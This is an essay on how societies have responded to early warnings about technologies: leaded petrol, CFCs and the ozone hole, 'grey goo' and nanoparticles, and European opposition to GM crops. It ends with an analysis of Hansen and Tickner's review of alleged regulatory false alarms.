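Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, looked for that harm in children. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he collected more than 2,000 children's milk teeth, which retain lead for years. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored about 5 points lower on intelligence tests, on average.

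The difference, which industry representatives called small, is minor for one child but matters more across a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If everyone loses 5 points, about 4.8 per cent score below 70 and about 1 per cent score above 130. Although the number of children with severe difficulties would roughly double, no doctor could identify the affected children individually.

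Needleman's study could not settle the matter on its own because it was observational, and children exposed to more lead often have other disadvantages. Later research supported him, including a pooled analysis of seven groups of children that found a loss of about 6 IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and a smaller loss from 10 to 20. These losses are hard to reconcile with Kehoe's threshold of about 80 micrograms. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms in 1976, well inside the range where researchers later found damage.

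Needleman wrote about the history of a dispute in which the industry attacked his character, and Nriagu plainly admires Patterson, so their judgements of Kehoe's motives deserve some caution. The contracts, the censored letters and Kehoe's own testimony are stronger evidence.

### How lead left petrol

Health was only one reason for removing lead. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on air pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that someone might invent a converter without platinum, so it also regulated lead on health grounds.

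Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe drafting that rule, which the EPA issued in December 1973. They say independent scientists and publicly funded research played an important part. The makers sued, arguing that nobody had shown that lead in the air had poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, rejecting the burden of proof that Kehoe had proposed half a century earlier. The court stated that action under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm and, ideally, prevent it.

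*Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of American sales to 1986, while Needleman and Gee give 1995. The dates differ because a limit that took effect in 1986 left only a trace of lead in the fuel, and the complete phase-out came later. Few other bans have left such clear evidence of the harm they prevented. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and household paint during this time, so petrol does not account for the whole fall.

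Japan was the first country to regulate leaded petrol. West Germany limited the lead content in 1972 and tightened the limit in 1976. A European directive of 1985 required every member state to offer unleaded petrol by October 1989, and leaded petrol was illegal in most of Europe by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Kehoe's first argument was still in use in 1995, when, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the British manufacturer Associated Octel described lead as a naturally occurring toxin like alcohol, sugar and salt.

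### From spray cans to Montreal

CFCs had been in use for over 40 years when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of them. Rain did not wash them out and nothing in the lower air broke them down. In a paper published in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each atom could then take part in two reactions:

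Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction and is released in a second to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

When the warning about CFCs was published, nobody had measured any loss of ozone from them. In 1975 DuPont took out newspaper advertisements promising to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol 50 years earlier.

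This time the public and the government acted before the harm was proven. Many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976. In 1977, Congress allowed the EPA to regulate substances that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. The federal ban on most CFC spray cans followed in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned them, but the European Community agreed only to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent.

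These bans did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or industrial solvents, and growth in these uses soon made up for much of the reduction in spray cans. A convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted so large a loss. NASA's software had flagged similar satellite readings as possible errors, and its scientists were still checking them. NASA then published coloured maps that showed the loss as a dark patch over Antarctica, and people began to call it the "ozone hole". It was a severe seasonal thinning, but the name was easy to grasp and suggested a damaged shield that needed repair.

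On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, after scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. Later amendments to the protocol required developed countries to phase them out completely by 1996.

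The response to CFCs was quick only compared with the response to leaded petrol. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and Harremoës and colleagues expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following half-century because children would grow up under a thinner ozone layer.

### Does framing explain the difference?

Kehoe framed lead as a danger in factories, whereas Molina and Rowland described damage to the ozone layer, which protects everyone. But much besides the framing had changed by the 1970s.

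| Possible explanation | Leaded petrol, 1925–26 | CFC spray cans, 1974–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Alcohol blends worked, but the industry denied that alternatives existed | Pumps, roll-ons and other propellants were already on sale |
| Producers | One seller, with three large companies behind it | A handful of large makers |
| Cost of stopping | A threat to powerful new cars and a major investment | Small for most consumers |
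| Research | Mostly paid for by the industry | Universities and government agencies as well as the industry |
| The harm | Dramatic in factories, invisible in the street | Invisible, but linked to cancer |
| Legal power to act | None at federal level | Several federal agencies |

The number of producers explains little of the difference between the responses to leaded petrol and CFCs. Both industries were concentrated, and fewer companies sold the lead additive than sold CFCs. A few producers can agree to give up a product as easily as they can agree to defend it, depending on what they expect to gain. DuPont defended CFCs for over a decade, then accepted controls once it had begun to see a market for replacements.

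The availability of substitutes explains more than framing does. American regulators banned CFCs in hairspray in 1978, when alternatives were cheap, but left CFCs in refrigerators alone for another decade. Framing cannot account for that gap, because the same scientists had warned that both uses threatened the ozone layer.

But what people hear can affect whether they believe a substitute exists. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a 30 per cent alcohol blend and told engineers that the fuel burned cleanly and did not knock, although he thought making enough alcohol from farm waste would be expensive. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were insisting that no other known substance would do what tetraethyl lead did. In tests in 1933, a 20 per cent alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the results. If the public had known about alcohol,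 they might have judged the risk of leaded petrol differently.

The effects of industry-funded research and framing are hard to separate, because each supported the other. While Kehoe's laboratory produced most of the data, few results challenged his model, and officials who believed the model had little reason to pay for other research. CFC makers also funded research, but they never controlled the field, and government scientists could test the theory with their own balloons, aircraft and satellites.

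The "looney gas" deaths caused at least as much dread as skin cancer, and they led to bans within weeks. The bans did not last because the industry persuaded officials that the danger to the workers who died did not extend to the public. Fear of CFCs was harder to contain in this way because the danger was not confined to workplaces, where ventilation could reduce it. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, had suggested hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. He disputed the reports, but the idea met with ridicule.

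People often give the ozone-hole image too much credit for the restrictions on CFCs. The spray-can bans came seven years before it, and negotiations towards a treaty had also begun before 1985. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates at Montreal had set the Antarctic loss aside because scientists had not yet explained it. But voters and ministers had seen the maps, so the image may have raised the pressure for a treaty without entering the formal discussions. It probably also helped governments to strengthen the protocol later.

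Better evidence for framing comes from Britain's treatment of leaded petrol. In 1981 the government decided to reduce the lead content but ruled out lead-free fuel, after its transport, energy and finance ministries defeated those for health and the environment. Two years later it accepted lead-free petrol within half an hour of an official commission recommending it. The available fuels had barely changed in that time, but the Campaign for Lead-Free Air had made the issue one of children's health. The campaign also had a millionaire's money, and an election was close, so the new framing was not the only cause. It was also not enough to secure a European directive, which needed West Germany's support. West Germany wanted catalytic converters because air pollution was killing its forests.

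These two cases cannot show how much the frame mattered compared with the law, the independence of the research or the growth of the environmental movement, because all of these changed between 1925 and 1974. If Patterson had made his measurements in 1925, Cumming would still have had no power to ban leaded petrol. If the EPA had existed then but had relied on Kehoe for its data, it might well have approved the fuel. Comparing countries that received the same warning at the same time would help more. America banned CFCs in spray cans while the European Community settled for a modest cut, although both had the same evidence and the same alternatives. Historians would still have to separate the effect of how each public understood the danger from the influence of chemical companies in Britain and France.

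## What did "grey goo" and "Frankenfood" do to warnings about nanotechnology and GM crops?

The phrase "ozone hole" was imprecise, but it drew attention to a real loss of ozone caused by chemicals that regulators were already discussing. "Grey goo" and "Frankenfood" were just as memorable, but neither described well what companies were about to sell. Grey goo was a mass of tiny machines that nobody knew how to build. "Frankenfood", a name for genetically modified (GM) food, suggested a monster but didn't identify a specific harm.

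### From a worst case to a headline

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described the grey goo danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected engineers to build "assemblers", machines small enough to put objects together molecule by molecule. An assembler that could copy itself would multiply as bacteria do. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, and one machine would become

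2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler calculated that self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth within two days if they never ran out of materials. In a flask they would run out almost at once, but machines that could use plants and soil as materials might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere. He later said he had described a worst case because he feared that excitement about the benefits would lead people to overlook the risks.

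Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might make them without rare materials. He proposed giving up some lines of research. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny machines that hunts people.

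The following April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, a bulletin from the French embassy in London, repeated the story and added that Crichton's novel had influenced the prince. In July 2004, the prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression and did not believe that robots would devour the planet. He wanted to know who would bear the risks of the techniques under discussion, and who would be liable if they went wrong. The headlines had turned these ordinary questions about a new industry into a prediction of the end of the world.

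### What the 2004 report was about

In June 2003, about two months after those headlines, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) gives the aim as a continuing public dialogue and a regulatory system that addressed public concerns. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group critical of big companies, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had already decided there was no problem and wanted eminent scientists to make the controversy go away. This is an opponent's guess about his motives, but the group was pleased with the result.

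The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, identifies an immediate need for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to control exposure to them. Nanoparticles are less than about 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), and manufacturers were already putting them in sunscreens. Unlike assemblers, they are not machines and do not copy themselves. They may be hazardous because small particles have a lot of surface for their mass. For spheres of diameter *d* and density *ρ*, the surface area per unit of mass is 6/(*ρd*), so particles 50 nanometres across have 100 times as much surface as the same mass of particles 5,000 nanometres across. A substance that does little in large grains may therefore react much more readily with lung tissue when the grains are tiny.

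The working group advised the government to treat nanoparticles as new substances, even where regulators had already approved the same chemical in bulk form. It discussed grey goo in an annex and said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-replicating machines were possible.

Drexler had moved away from his own scenario a few weeks earlier. In a June 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described small factories that could make more factories, so output would still double repeatedly. The factories would depend on people to supply their materials and could not replicate out of control. University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had dismissed grey goo as a myth, but he still held that runaway replicators were physically possible. He had withdrawn only the idea that molecular manufacturing would need them.

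### Did grey goo crowd out the nearer danger?

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that talk of runaway machines had "hampered rational public debate" and diverted attention from serious issues. The issues he named were research paths and strategic competition, though people sometimes quote him as evidence that grey goo distracted the public from toxic nanoparticles. He was worried about molecular manufacturing, his own subject, which many scientists had come to treat as science fiction. In a published exchange in 2003, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of scaring children. Chemists who wanted public money for better materials had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler.

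The order of events suggests that the image of grey goo helped draw attention to warnings about nanoparticles. In early 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials because nobody had tested them properly. Grey goo made the front pages that spring, the government commissioned its study in June, and the study put nanoparticles at the centre of the British debate. A member of the study's working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week passed without another scare story, and presented the report as a common-sense response. The scare gave the group an audience for a less dramatic and better-supported warning. But ministers also wanted to avoid another row like the one over GM food, and might have ordered a study anyway.

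Funding came more slowly. The working group wanted a research centre on the toxicity of nanoparticles, costing £5 million to £6 million a year, but the government declined to fund it. In 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, found that Britain had spent about £600,000 a year on such research over five years. Grey goo is a poor explanation for the low spending, because no programme on self-replicating machines had taken the funds, and governments were generally spending little on the hazards of technologies they hoped to sell.

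The more immediate danger, that carbon nanotubes might act like asbestos, was worth studying. In 2008 a team that included Anthony Seaton, a member of the working group, injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment did not show that people would inhale enough nanotubes to fall ill, but it gave manufacturers a specific shape to avoid.

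### An American word and a European revolt

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1992. The US Food and Drug Administration had just decided that most GM foods would need no special approval. Lewis suggested that if companies wanted to sell such food, it might be time for the villagers to light their torches and march on the castle.

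The "Frankenfood" joke performs most of Entman's framing functions at once. It supplies a culprit, the scientist who has gone too far, and a remedy, destroying what he has made. It does not specify the harm, so people worried about allergies, superweeds or the power of seed companies could all use the word. This made it useful to a broad coalition and very hard to refute, since evidence that a tomato is safe to eat does not answer a complaint about who owns the seed.

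American journalists took up "Frankenfood". According to the Genetic Literacy Project, which is sympathetic to biotechnology, the press first welcomed a slow-ripening tomato from the company Calgene but later wrote about "killer tomatoes" and "tomatogate". Most Americans kept eating GM food anyway. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports that by about 2000, GM seed accounted for over half of the American soybean crop and more than 70 per cent of the cotton. BioCentury's *Bringing 'Frankenfood' campaign to the U.S* (1999) found that the American public had mostly ignored the European uproar. The Cultural Cognition Project argues that ordinary Americans have no real opinion about GM food, so surveys that ask whether they fear it are not valid.

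British shoppers, too, were willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified, and it sold well. The name "Frankenfood" alone did not turn people against the product.

Bauer and Gaskell, in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, treat two later events as the turning point. In late 1996, the first American harvest to include Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soya reached Europe by ship. In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned Dolly from an adult sheep's cell. Bauer and Gaskell think both events might have faded quickly from public attention if concern about biotechnology had not been building slowly since the 1970s.

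Europeans had also just been through the mad cow disease scandal. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably killed people. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed opinion about various technologies, rates both mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep as having low relevance to GM crops. Neither involved genetic modification, since the disease spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle and Dolly was a copy of an existing animal. Yet opposition to GM organisms rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The GM soya arrived in the same period, so the rise cannot be attributed to mad cow disease and Dolly alone.

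*GM Foods* (Birks, 2000) describes sensational headlines in the British press that peaked over ten days in February 1999, after which major retailers refused to stock GM foods, a technology scientists had been working on for some 20 years. The immediate trigger was a group of scientists' public defence of Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said that GM potatoes harmed his rats. Reviewers for the Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed. But according to a summary by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Durant and Lindsey (2000), who studied the coverage for Parliament, thought this trigger was not necessarily even the most important influence on the row.

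### When Europe stopped approving GM crops

Accounts differ on when Europe stopped approving new GM products, partly because no law ever imposed the halt. *More than a Food Fight* called it a three-year moratorium in 2001, which puts the start in 1998, while the Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* says 1999. Both dates have a basis, since the European Union made its last approval under the old rules in October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block further approvals until there were new rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

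The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for sale. AI Impacts states that the moratorium "persists today", but this confuses approving crops with growing them. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly for animal feed, but European farmers grow them on very little land. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the total area at less than that of Greater London, most of it Spanish maize, while the United States devotes almost 600 times as much land to GM crops.

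Accounts differ on how much public fear contributed to the halt. The United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization, and *Seeds, food and trade wars* calls any direct link between opinion polls and that dispute tenuous and gives more weight to interest groups on both sides. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the split to a broader change in how European politicians dealt with risk. On that account, GM crops reached Europe at a bad time for any product that depended on public trust in regulators.

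### What the press coverage can explain

A hostile press does not appear to explain why Europeans were clearly more opposed to GM food than Americans. "Worlds Apart?", published in *Science* in July 1999 by George Gaskell, Martin Bauer, John Durant and Nick Allum, compared American and European newspaper coverage of biotechnology from 1984 to 1996 and set it against public surveys from 1996 and 1997. The European coverage was, if anything, more favourable than the American.

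One explanation Gaskell and his co-authors considered was that the amount of coverage matters more than its tone. Readers who see experts argue at length may conclude that there is something to argue about, even if most of the articles are reassuring. They also found that Americans trusted their regulators much more than Europeans trusted theirs. Europeans knew more textbook biology, yet they were more likely to believe threatening ideas, such as that eating a GM fruit could alter a person's genes.

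The study compared two continents that differ in many ways, so it could not isolate the effect of newspapers. Its press data also stopped in 1996, before Dolly and well before the headlines of February 1999. The study is good evidence against the claim that scare stories created European opposition from nothing, but it shows little about how much they added to it later.

### How repetition makes a danger seem likelier

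Two theories try to explain how a modest or unproven risk can cause a large reaction. Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the first, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. They compared news of a hazard to a signal passing through relay stations. Scientists, reporters, campaigners and officials each pass the news on and choose which part to stress. The public then reads the event as a sign of something larger, such as a careless industry, and reacts by avoiding products or demanding rules. The effects can spread to other companies and technologies. These groups can also weaken the signal, as they did for decades with leaded petrol.

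This describes the spillover from mad cow disease quite well. The event concerned beef, but people took it as a sign that officials would call food safe before they knew it was, and that worry applied equally to soya. A weakness of the theory is that "amplification" implies a correct level of concern, normally based on the experts' estimate of the risk, even when the dispute is about whether to believe the experts. The theory also fits almost any outcome after the event, since a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation.

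In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a mechanism they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear, others recall it more easily, so more people find it plausible and voice it too.

Part of the process is that people mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that GM soya is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. She treats each worried friend as independent evidence that doubles the odds. After five friends, the odds are 32 to 9, or a probability of 78 per cent. But if all five had read the same newspaper article, she has only one piece of evidence, so she should double the odds once, to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

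The other part is about reputation and doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs. A supermarket manager who thinks GM soya is safe may still remove it after a rival does, because he does not want to be the last one selling it. Customers who see that it has gone may then conclude that it was unsafe. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades on purpose. BioCentury reported in 1999 that the publicists behind an earlier American campaign against Alar, a chemical used on apples, were trying to bring the Frankenfood campaign to the United States.

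Fear of GM food faded more slowly than the headlines about it, which suggests that a cascade was not the only cause. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which 86 per cent of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 1999, 66 per cent in 2010 and 60 per cent in 2019. Campaigners kept repeating their case, which may explain some of this, but a belief that lasts 20 years probably has other support.

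### Wynne's reply

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, thought both the fear and the theories about it had been misdescribed. In his view, many people were judging institutions, but experts heard a claim that GM food was poisonous, answered with evidence that it was not, and then blamed public ignorance when this didn't satisfy people.

According to the NZ Herald, British scientists, businesses and ministers blamed calls for a moratorium on pressure groups influencing an ill-informed public, and in February 1999 Tony Blair, the prime minister, rejected a moratorium in the *Daily Telegraph* under the headline "We stand firm". The University of Houston's *Genetically Modified Nonsense* later argued that a largely uninformed public had let activists define the debate with names like "frankenfoods".

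Wynne and his colleagues, led by Claire Marris, ran 55 focus groups in five European countries and published the results in 2001. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, who had decided, and what would happen if something unexpected went wrong. They seldom demanded zero risk. They saw mad cow disease as a typical example of how officials behave when they are unsure, though they did not think it had anything to do with plant genes. It was relevant evidence about officials' behavior, so AI Impacts' low rating is fair as a judgment about biology but not about regulators.

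Other research supports this. Smith (2004), in *Genetically Modified Foods*, reports a remarkably weak statistical relationship between knowing more science and favouring GM foods. The relationship should have been much stronger if ignorance were the cause of opposition. Times Higher Education covered work by social scientists who concluded that the public had a "sophisticated grasp" of the main issues and advised experts to be frank about the limits of their own knowledge. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, found that adoption had suffered because people saw the companies as secretive and aggressive. This largely surprised the companies, which saw their work as humanitarian and green.

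Newspapers may have made the misunderstanding worse. Li (2006) found in *Framing the Debate*, a thesis on the British press, that the dominant story was about risk, which it treated as a fact that science could confirm or disprove. Such coverage would have turned a reader's objection to seed patents into a question of safety, such as whether GM food harmed rats.

Wynne's account does not cover everyone. Some people did hold false beliefs about safety, including the Europeans who thought a GM fruit could change their genes. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites a 2016 survey in China in which nearly 14 per cent of respondents believed GM technology was a form of bioterrorism against their country. Focus groups also encourage thoughtful answers, so someone who gives a considered view of corporate power in one may simply feel queasy about GM food in a shop. Distrust of a regulator, even when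 justified, is weak evidence that a particular crop is dangerous.

### In what sense were these over-reactions?

Only the press overreacted to grey goo, and no government banned anything because of it. Britain got a useful study of nanoparticles. The warning probably did the most harm to Drexler's own field, because its vivid worst case gave other scientists an easy reason to ignore the more careful arguments around it.

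GM crops are harder to judge because "Frankenfood" covered several complaints. As a warning that the food would make people ill, it looks like a false alarm. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* reports that major scientific bodies consider food from GM crops as safe as other food. In *Agricultural GMOs and their associated pesticides*, Antoniou, Robinson and colleagues (2023) object to critics being accused of spreading misinformation, but they hold a minority position.

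The environmental complaint had more evidence behind it. British trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds, seeds and insects in fields of herbicide-resistant beet and oilseed rape than in ordinary ones, though GM maize fields had more. The cause was the weedkiller that farmers could now use, and the name "Frankenfood" gave people no reason to examine it. Complaints about ownership, which feeding trials cannot settle, have also persisted. According to a chapter on GM crops in the series that Harremoës and colleagues began, patents on the crops often block further innovation, and the crops suit large single-crop farms better than poor farmers.

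European shoppers also had little to lose by refusing GM food. Herbicide-resistant soya saved farmers work but was no cheaper or tastier in the shops, so even a tiny doubt was enough reason not to buy it. Europeans were more willing to accept genetic modification when the benefit was clear. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, found widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe but support for medical uses of the same science.

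The halt succeeded in getting labels and traceability, and it ended once those rules were in place, but it went on too long as a response to a health risk. In 2006 a trade panel ruled that the Union had caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe. Some of the harm fell on people with much less choice than European shoppers. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because it might be genetically modified, citing public health and the country's exports to Europe.

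Since 2015, European governments have been able to ban growing a GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that it is dangerous. If that option had existed in 1999, ministers who objected to the seed companies could have said so, and fewer people might have concluded that the food was poisonous.

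## How often have early warnings been false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged over-reactions for the European Environment Agency and found that only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive. They put GM organisms among the cases on which "the jury is still out", though critics of regulation often describe Europe's response to GM crops as a needless scare. The study covered only alleged over-reactions, so it doesn't show how often warnings in general are false alarms, and the true figure is unknown.

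The agency's first volume of case histories, in 2001, contained only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for such cases themselves. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who thought governments regulated too much.

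For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and searched scientific journals if they found neither. They then checked their two conditions, which were whether regulators had acted and whether there was high confidence that the suspected risk was absent.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
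| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Flu and maize disease are natural threats, so only saccharin and irradiation are useful evidence about warnings against technologies.

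### Two false alarms under one food law

Saccharin and irradiation have little in common physically, but American law treated both as food additives. A 1958 law required companies to show that an additive was safe before they sold it, and it defined additives to include sources of radiation. Its Delaney clause prohibited the approval of any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in rats that had eaten a diet of 5 per cent saccharin. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match that dose. But the Delaney clause made no exception for high test doses or useful additives, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban that November and required a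 warning label instead.

Researchers later found that the way saccharin causes tumours in rats does not seem to apply to people. High doses produce tiny solid particles in a rat's urine, which irritate its bladder, but human urine has a different chemistry. Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that rats would be such a poor guide to the risk in people. That is a good defence of taking the tumours seriously, but it gives weaker support to a law that made a ban the standard remedy whatever the dose.

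Irradiation passes gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams through food to kill insects and bacteria or delay ripening. The FDA approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew permission for bacon in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring among animals that had eaten irradiated food. It approved no more foods until the 1980s.

Classifying irradiation as a food additive made it very hard to test. Toxicologists usually give animals far more of an additive than people would eat, often aiming for a hundredfold safety margin. If an additive makes up 0.1 per cent of the human diet, they can make it 10 per cent of a rat's feed, but they cannot give a rat 100 times as much irradiated chicken. Researchers tried using much more radiation, but the animals refused to eat the food. They also could not isolate every chemical the radiation had created and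 feed each one to animals separately.

American law classifies a radiation source as a food additive but not an oven, although cooking also creates new chemicals in food. Once scientists compared irradiation with cooking, they could ask the more useful question of whether irradiation produced anything unusual in harmful amounts. The WHO found that virtually all the chemicals in irradiated food also occurred naturally in food or formed when people heated it. In 1981 it judged food irradiated at doses below 10 kilograys to be safe. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies and found only five good enough to support safety on their own. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and later fruit, vegetables and meat, and it required labels on irradiated whole foods.

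Hansen and Tickner count food irradiation as a false positive only for consumers' health. They found no similar evidence that it was safe for the workers who operated the equipment, or that large-scale use would not increase the threat of terrorism. They also think cleaner farms and factories could prevent many of the infections that irradiation is meant to prevent. However, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year.

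### Why four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate

The 88 cases are all warnings that someone had already claimed were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner agreed with about 5 per cent of these claims, which is a good reason to distrust the lists the cases came from. But the figure can't be used to estimate how often warnings are false, because the cases are not a representative sample of all warnings.

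Lists of alleged over-reactions may not contain an unusually high share of false alarms. Some of the people who compiled them objected to regulation for reasons other than the warning being false, and they included real hazards such as damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Minor scares that cost companies little money were also less likely to attract complaints, even if they were entirely false.

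The cases also overlap. Agent Orange, the herbicide 2,4,5-T, dioxin and the contaminated town of Times Beach have separate entries, although the main concern in all four was dioxin. Hansen and Tickner classed Agent Orange as a real risk but 2,4,5-T as undecided, even though Agent Orange was about half 2,4,5-T.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and a few of their classifications are surprising. They counted the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe at normal levels. They classed mad cow disease as undecided, even though its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

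Counting only the alarms that regulators acted on leaves out some of the clearest false ones. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. A measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 had more than a thousand reported cases, many among young people who had missed the vaccine during the scare. This alarm does not count as a regulatory false positive, although it did more harm than the label on saccharin. But the alarms that regulators did not act on cannot all be counted as false, because they also include warnings about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

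Requiring high confidence excludes other cases, because harmlessness is difficult to prove. If researchers follow *n* people and none falls ill, the true risk could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 people. This assumes the illness never occurs otherwise, and detecting a slight rise in a common cancer is harder. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had judged only one substance probably not carcinogenic to humans.

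The share of false alarms therefore depends on how one treats the doubtful cases. Among the 32 cases that were clearly either real risks or regulatory false positives, 12.5 per cent were false positives. If every undecided case and every unregulated alarm were also counted as false, there would be 47 false alarms among the 88 cases, or 53 per cent. Neither figure applies to warnings in general, because the cases come from lists of complaints.

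### Is the fear of false alarms misplaced?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators should worry more about the dangers they miss than about false alarms. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that critics have exaggerated how often regulators act on risks that turn out not to exist. It cannot show how many mistakes regulators would make if they acted on weaker evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 suspected hazards are real. Under a strict standard of proof, regulators restrict 50 of the real hazards and 9 harmless products, so 15 per cent of their restrictions are mistakes. Under a looser standard, they restrict 90 real hazards and 180 harmless products, so two-thirds of their restrictions are mistakes. The looser standard is still better if missing a hazard does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a needless restriction, because it catches 40 more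 hazards and adds 171 needless restrictions.

Hansen and Tickner give several reasons why American and European regulators tend to need strong evidence: courts can overturn their rules, they may have to show that the benefits exceed the costs, and the companies affected can accuse them of causing hysteria. These obstacles probably help to explain why false positives are rare. Removing them would let regulators act on more real hazards and more false alarms.

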